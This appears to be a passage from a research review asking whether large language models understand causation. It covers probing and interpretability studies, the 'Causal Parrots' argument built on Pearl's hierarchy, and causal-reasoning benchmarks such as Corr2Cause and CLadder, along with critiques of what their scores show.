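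Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and, for 48% of them, found a matrix that reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. Linear methods failed on some of the others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers about chief executives. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies did worst, perhaps because so many answers are possible. If so, "causes" may be difficult too, since an accident can lead to injury, a traffic jam or a lawsuit.

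The method can also reveal a fact that the model's answer contradicts. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the right answer first in 2% of cases, but the matrix recovered it from the state for the subject in 54%. The correct fact came from training, so this test is more relevant than CLadder to the question about stored relations. However, none of the 47 relations is causal. They include capital cities, the colours of fruit, antonyms, and which tool people use for a task.

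Even a matrix that works well may not represent the relation it was made for. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of all the other relations. Some matrices worked well for several relations, although a matrix that represented one specific relation should fail on the rest. For the gender associated with a personal characteristic, the matrix made for that relation did worse than the one made for the gender associated with an occupation. Christ and colleagues conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as a country or a gender, rather than particular relations.

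For causal statements, a matrix that turned "car accident" into "injury" might only extract the harm that people associate with accidents. It would then give the same output for "car accident causes", "car accident is followed by" and "car accident reminds people of", so it would capture only that the two concepts occur together. The check by Christ and colleagues could settle this if it were applied to causal relations, but their extended set of 79 relations also contains none.

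In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons (single units inside a layer) that respond to particular relations in Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each of 12 relations, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others, which is about 0.4% of the neurons they considered in the smaller model. They then switched these neurons off and tested the model on 50 other facts with the same relation but different people, companies or places.

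Switching off the 3,000 neurons identified for a relation lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons changed little. Since the test facts shared no names with the facts used to find the neurons, the neurons must contribute to the relation or to the type of question. But they were not exclusive to one relation. The sets for "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 neurons, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another. All 12 relations tested were factual, and none was causal.

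### Studies that include causal relations

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models a few examples of a relation and asked for the next answer. The seven relations included antonyms, translations and a causal relation that maps a cause to its effect, such as rain to wet. The examples were open questions in English, open questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions.

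Activation patching identified the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, with the largest effect on the answer. A separate analysis identified the heads whose output was similar for the same relation regardless of format. The two groups hardly overlapped, and their top five heads had none in common in any of the four models. The heads that most affected the answer were therefore mostly not the ones that represented the relation independently of its format.

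This could explain why a model appears to have learned a relation in one format but not in another, as in the tests with arrows and yes-or-no questions. The evidence is weaker for the causal relation in particular, because the scores that identified the heads combine all seven relations. The set also contains no relation from effect to cause, so a model could complete "rain → wet" from association alone, without having to reject "wet → rain".

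In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 small processes cause and effect, the only relation they tested, in sentences with "because" and "so". The attention heads that connect the words of the cause with those of the effect were mostly in the first two or three of the model's 12 layers. The researchers then made sentences nonsensical by replacing an object or a place, and used activation patching to find the heads that respond to the change. A few heads in the later layers accounted for most of the response, including one in each of layers 8, 10 and 11.

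Lee and colleagues suggest that the model detects the wording of a causal sentence first and its meaning later. But their nonsensical sentences keep the connective and change the concepts, while the 2020 test changes only the relation between the concepts. A head that detects only whether craft fairs go with handmade gifts would respond to their change as strongly as one that represents why somebody went to the fair. Telling these heads apart would require the same patching on pairs of sentences that join the same two phrases with "because" or "so", where only one sentence is true.

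## What agreement with a causal statement says about understanding

Suppose a model accepts "car accident causes injury" in every wording, accepts the converse and rejects the reversed statements. Some researchers would still deny that it understands causes, because it could have learned all these answers from text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models recite the causal knowledge in their training data.

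Zečević and colleagues' main example is that higher places are colder. A person can learn this by measuring altitude and temperature in many cities or by reading it in an encyclopedia. They suggest that only learning from measurements is what we mean by understanding. A language model gets only the text. It also learns false statements the same way it learns true ones, which they think explains why its causal answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

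### Pearl's three levels

The argument uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Association questions are about what to expect after observing something. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody changed something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different.

Zečević and colleagues illustrate the levels with a real correlation: countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. The likely explanation is wealth. In their simplified version, a country is rich or poor with equal probability, and two further coin flips decide the rest:

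high chocolate consumption = rich AND first coin shows heads

many laureates = rich AND second coin shows heads

In a different world, chocolate does produce laureates. A quarter of countries happen to eat a lot of it, and this raises their chance of having many laureates from 1/6 to 1/2. The statistics about chocolate and laureates are the same in both worlds.

| Level | Question | Wealth explains both | Chocolate is the cause |
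|---|---|---|---|
| association | What share of countries with high consumption have many laureates? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| intervention | What share of all countries would have many laureates if every country had to eat a lot of chocolate? | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| counterfactual | A country has high consumption and many laureates. Would it also have had many with low consumption? | yes | depends on how chocolate works |

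No amount of data on the two quantities would show which world we live in. This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which observational data cannot settle causal questions without added causal assumptions. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen also draws on Pearl to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and concludes that they therefore cannot represent other minds either.

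### Causal facts as data

Zečević and colleagues point out a loophole in the theorem, which seems to rule out causal knowledge in a model that learns only correlations. Text includes statements about what causes what, as well as facts such as how much chocolate people eat. Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" causal model as one whose observational data can be used to answer questions about interventions in another model. Their example has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who observes this value can work out that forcing people to eat chocolate would leave the share of countries with many laureates at 1/4. A language model that reads "wealth explains both" is in a similar position.

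Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains all the causal successes of language models, meaning that whenever a model gives the right answer, the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises the training error. To prove this, one would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that answering with those facts minimises the training error, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only the third.

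*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) therefore calls the claim a conjecture that its experiments do not establish in general. Counts of training text make part of it plausible, since many causal relations appear there far more often in the right direction than in the wrong one. But the conjecture is hard to refute. Training rewards a right answer whether the model repeats it or works it out, so a lower loss does not show which the model did.

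The loophole also weakens the argument from the hierarchy theorem, one of the reasons Zečević and colleagues give for denying that language models are causal. The theorem concerns observational data, but a good deal of text reports experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) agrees that a language model has only absorbed the way people write about causes, but adds that the regularities in that writing track real causes because the writers understood them.

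### What the models did in 2022 and 2023

In an earlier paper, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) tested whether models respond to the difference between "related" and "causes". They took six small causal graphs on subjects such as cancer, driving and earthquakes. For every pair of variables, in both orders, they asked GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Aleph Alpha's Luminous five questions. Three, such as "Are X and Y causally related?", should get the same answer whichever variable comes first. The other two, "Does X cause Y?" and "Does X influence Y?", are about one direction.

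With the first kind of question, OPT often linked two variables in both directions. With the second kind it settled on a single direction for several of these pairs, and its graphs came closer to the correct ones. *Causal Parrots* later measured the effect as the increase in the share of links that have only one direction. The share rose by 0.17 to 1.00 in 22 of 23 combinations of model and graph, and stayed the same in the remaining one. This is evidence against mere pair co-occurrence, which would give a model no reason to treat the two kinds of question differently. (A link with one direction can still point the wrong way.)

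GPT-3's graphs also changed a lot between wordings. Luminous produced fewer links when "fitness" replaced "mobility", and OPT produced more when "aging" replaced "age". Willig and colleagues conclude that such models may be no more than "smart dictionaries", but add that whether a model understands a cause or just knows it seems irrelevant for tasks that don't require generalising.

*Causal Parrots* also includes a test that a model cannot pass by recalling single facts. The model is given the statements that A causes B and B causes C, and must answer whether A causes C. The 20 questions used chains of up to ten variables, some with shuffled statements or random letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. In another version, with everyday phrases and invented words such as "Quab",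 it answered 13 of 15 correctly, including all six questions about invented things.

Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had trained on an earlier version of their paper, but say they cannot prove it. When they added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-3 also got all 20 right. They object that a model may then only be copying the pattern of reasoning, though they concede that people do this too, as when children apply an arithmetic method without seeing why it works. Even so, the models did more than repeat causal facts, because no text states what a Quab causes. They may have repeated a rule for combining such facts.

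A further experiment turned 16,567 cause–effect pairs from ConceptNet's causal triples into true and reversed statements in five wordings, embedded them, and classified each new statement by its nearest neighbour. When the new statement was about the effect of driving style on remaining fuel, four of the five wordings were nearest to a true statement about driving and fuel. The wording with "cause" was nearest to the reversed statement "lack of fuel causes driving", so the method rejected a true relation. This kind of error is unsurprising because the embeddings of true and reversed statements are highly similar.

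### Learning causes from other people

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion in a 2023 paper on causal reasoning in language models. They used the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Researchers normally use these pairs to test methods that infer from measurements which variable is the cause. Language models identified the cause with high accuracy from the variables' names alone.

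Zečević and colleagues object that the facts may have been in the models' training text, and they say that Kıcıman and colleagues themselves accept this as a reasonable explanation of their results. Zečević and colleagues also note that the makers of the dataset do not guarantee that every label is right, and that some pairs are obscure, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. This objection is weaker, because doubtful labels should lower a model's score and so do not explain a high one.

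Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* reports that the models also solved newly constructed cases. But the case for using the models does not depend on whether they do more than repeat. Kıcıman and colleagues propose combining a model's answers with human checking and formal causal methods, and a researcher who wants to know which variables might affect a disease can use a good list whatever its source. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took a similar view in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They thought that the models of that time could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge or support high-stakes decisions.

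People also get much of their causal knowledge from others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that people learn causes through instruction, explanation and stories, and that a trusted teacher's description can be as useful as direct experience. It adds that large collections of text contain causal descriptions, which language models are beginning to use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* argues that reports can contain measurements, the results of interventions and reliable causal knowledge. Zečević and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that people, too, recall that higher places are colder without looking at any data.

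The parallel has limits, because people who read about accidents have also fallen over, broken things and seen what happened next, and they can connect what they read with that experience. It is therefore better to ask what a model can do with a causal fact than where the model got it.

### Four abilities

One can separate four things that people might mean when they say that a model understands a causal relation.

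| Ability | Example | Could text supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| telling a true causal statement from a false one | accepting "car accident causes injury" and rejecting "injury causes car accident" | yes, if it states the relation often enough |
| restating it from the other end | accepting "injury is caused by car accident" | yes, if it states the converse too |
| inferring an unstated cause from evidence | concluding from crash records that a new road layout causes accidents | not if the evidence is new |
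| predicting the result of an intervention | estimating how many injuries a lower speed limit would prevent | only for interventions that somebody has described |

Relation-labelled statements test the first two abilities. To prefer "car accident causes injury" to the alternatives, a model needs only to have learned that people write it, and that regularity belongs to Pearl's first level, association. This is easy to miss because the statement itself makes a claim at the second level, intervention, by implying that preventing accidents would prevent injuries.

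These abilities do not always go together in people either. Someone who has only been told that smoking causes cancer can predict that quitting lowers the risk, but may not know how to establish a causal link from data. A statistician can infer from a table that one unfamiliar chemical affects another without having read anything about either.

### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called Corr2Cause to test the third ability. Each item describes which variables in a closed system are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation, and the model has to decide whether that relation must hold. The variables are only letters, so background knowledge doesn't help.

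For example, suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Must A directly cause C? It may help to think of A as rain, B as a sprinkler on a timer and C as a wet lawn. Since A and B are independent, neither causes the other, so the only links are between A and C and between B and C. The arrows can then point in four ways:

| Graph | Would A and B be independent? | Does A cause C? |
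|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | no | yes |
| A ← C ← B | no | no |
| A ← C → B | no | no |
| A → C ← B | yes | yes |

Only the last graph fits, so A must cause C and the right answer is "valid". Now change the premise, so that A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C. The other three graphs fit this description, and A causes C in only one of them, so the answer is "invalid". (The test assumes that there are no hidden variables and that no independence arises by coincidence.)

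The paper reports 415,944 items with two to six variables, but its formula gives half that number, and Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, later gives the total as over 200,000. About 18.6% of the proposed relations are valid, so the main score is F1 on the valid ones.

In 2023, Jin and colleagues tested 17 existing models on Corr2Cause and found that they did little better than chance. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.08, and the best model, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had 33.38. Uniform random guessing scored 20.38, but a model could beat that without telling valid relations from invalid ones, since one version of GPT-3 got 26.43 by calling every relation valid. Training on Corr2Cause raised a RoBERTa model's score to 94.74. That score fell to 55.45 when the researchers reworded the proposed relations and to 67.87 when they renamed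 the variables using letters from the other end of the alphabet, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about the wording of the test.

Reasoning models changed these results considerably. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested models on 1,162 Corr2Cause items without training them on the benchmark. With a single prompt, DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 64.57 and OpenAI's o3-mini 66.28. Splitting the task into four prompts raised the scores to 79.83 and 83.83.

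These scores don't show that the models would have found the method by themselves. The single prompt already told them to use the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding causal graphs, and listed its steps:

1. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, or become independent given others.
2. Find the variables that, like the wet lawn, are common effects of two unlinked causes.
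3. Fix the direction of further links where only one direction is consistent with the rest.
4. Check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that remains.

In the version with four prompts, o3-mini made almost no errors in the first two steps (F1 of 1.00 and 0.99). Most of its errors came in the last step, where its F1 was 0.84. It could therefore do more than repeat causal facts, since it carried out a causal inference on letters it knew nothing about. The models of 2026 are much stronger and would probably score higher.

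### Inferring causes from real documents

Real evidence about causes is seldom a list of statistical independences. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, then asked models to reconstruct it from the remaining text. On average, a paper has about 40,000 characters, and its diagram has 25 variables and 37 links. They also gave the models the number of variables, because otherwise the models could not know how much detail to include.

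The best of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 of 0.535. When Saklad and colleagues gave it the names of all the variables, so that it only had to find the links, it scored 0.551. They conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning rather than identifying the variables. Scores were also about half as high for the papers that mentioned the fewest of their variables as for those that mentioned the most. As an example, they describe a text about athletes who trained more, then seemed more confident, then did better in competitions, where a reader infers the causes without being told.

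The error analysis suggests a more charitable reading. Of the links that the models proposed, 85 to 90% had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33% matched the diagram. A paper's diagram shows only some of the causal links that could be drawn, so a model that chooses others gets a low score without necessarily being wrong. Saklad and colleagues offer a case study with a human expert as evidence that people can do the task, but we would need scores from many people to know what a good result is. The models reversed the direction of fewer than 1.1% of the links that they matched, so confusing causes with effects is not what makes the task hard for them.

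Yamin, Gupta and colleagues report that models often rely on superficial heuristics when they infer causes from narratives.

### Predicting the results of interventions

CLadder, whose stories Ding and Zhang used for their probes, covers all three of Pearl's levels and so includes the fourth ability. Recent reasoning models regularly get over 90% of its questions right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines what such scores mean.

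An analysis of 9,866 new questions generated with the CLadder program found patterns that give away the answers. Many questions about interventions state two probabilities, for instance how often smokers and non-smokers fall ill, and ask whether smoking would make illness more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even though doing so confuses association with intervention, which Pearl's levels distinguish. In the world where wealth explains both chocolate and laureates, the same comparison (1/2 against 1/6) would wrongly suggest that eating chocolate produces laureates. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy on CLadder using superficial features of the questions.

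Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a correct calculation needs. Without the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, accuracy fell further but remained 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models were probably trained on CLadder data and learned its patterns.

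Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because when only one of two probabilities is missing, the other still helps. A model told that 90% of smokers fall ill can guess that the figure for non-smokers is lower. Common sense may also make up for some of the missing probabilities. Still, the result shows that a model can score high on CLadder without doing the calculation the benchmark is supposed to test.

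The models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on the counterfactual questions of CounterBench, where guessing gives about 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. This complicates the explanation that Clarke and colleagues prefer, because if the frontier models had relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should have done well on CounterBench too. The questions, or the way the models had to answer them, could also partly explain why all the frontier models scored so close to chance.

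Current models do better on some other causal tasks. In one ranking in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, GPT-6's pass rate was 96.1% and GPT-5.5's was 81.0%.

### From passing the test to "understands causation"

A statement test covers only the first two abilities, so a model can pass it without the other two. It may have stored the sentences or learned how often people state the relation in each direction. If the test uses only active statements, a model can pass by relying on word order, as Joshi and colleagues' models did.

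A claim about understanding would require evidence of the third and fourth abilities on material that the model cannot have read. The Corr2Cause results of 2025 provide some such evidence, although the prompt supplied the method. The CLadder results are weaker evidence because the questions, though newly generated by a program, can repeat old patterns.

A critic could accept evidence for all four abilities and still deny that the model understands anything. If understanding means having learned from one's own measurements, then testing a model's answers can't settle whether it understands, and Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that output alone can't distinguish understanding from knowing. This position is consistent, but it is a claim about the word "understanding". It implies nothing about which causal questions a model will get wrong, and by the same definition people don't understand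 most of what they know about medicine and history.

### From failing the test to "knows only co-occurrence"

It is no safer to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In tests by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt presented this as what most people say and continued with "but in reality", GPT-3 answered that they weigh the same. The second prompt added no information about weights, so the first answer did not show that GPT-3 lacked the fact. Similarly, a rare template or an awkward question format can hide what a model has learned about car accidents.

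A model may fail on the converse only because of the reversal curse. In that case, it has the first ability for that relation but lacks the second, and "co-occurrence" poorly describes what it has learned, since the pair co-occurs equally in both directions.

A model that fails for lack of knowledge may still have learned more than which concepts co-occur. It may have learned the relation between two concepts in one wording and fail on a synonym, or it may never have read about the fact. It is reasonable to conclude that a model has learned only co-occurrence if it strongly associates two concepts but shows no preference between true and reversed statements, provided the templates are balanced and the result holds both in its probabilities and in its answers to several prompt formats.

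A model's failures of inference are even weaker evidence about which causal facts it has learned. In 2023, GPT-4 did little better on Corr2Cause than a model that always answered "valid", but it would be strange to conclude that GPT-4 had not learned that accidents cause injury. Many people would also get the item about A, B and C wrong.
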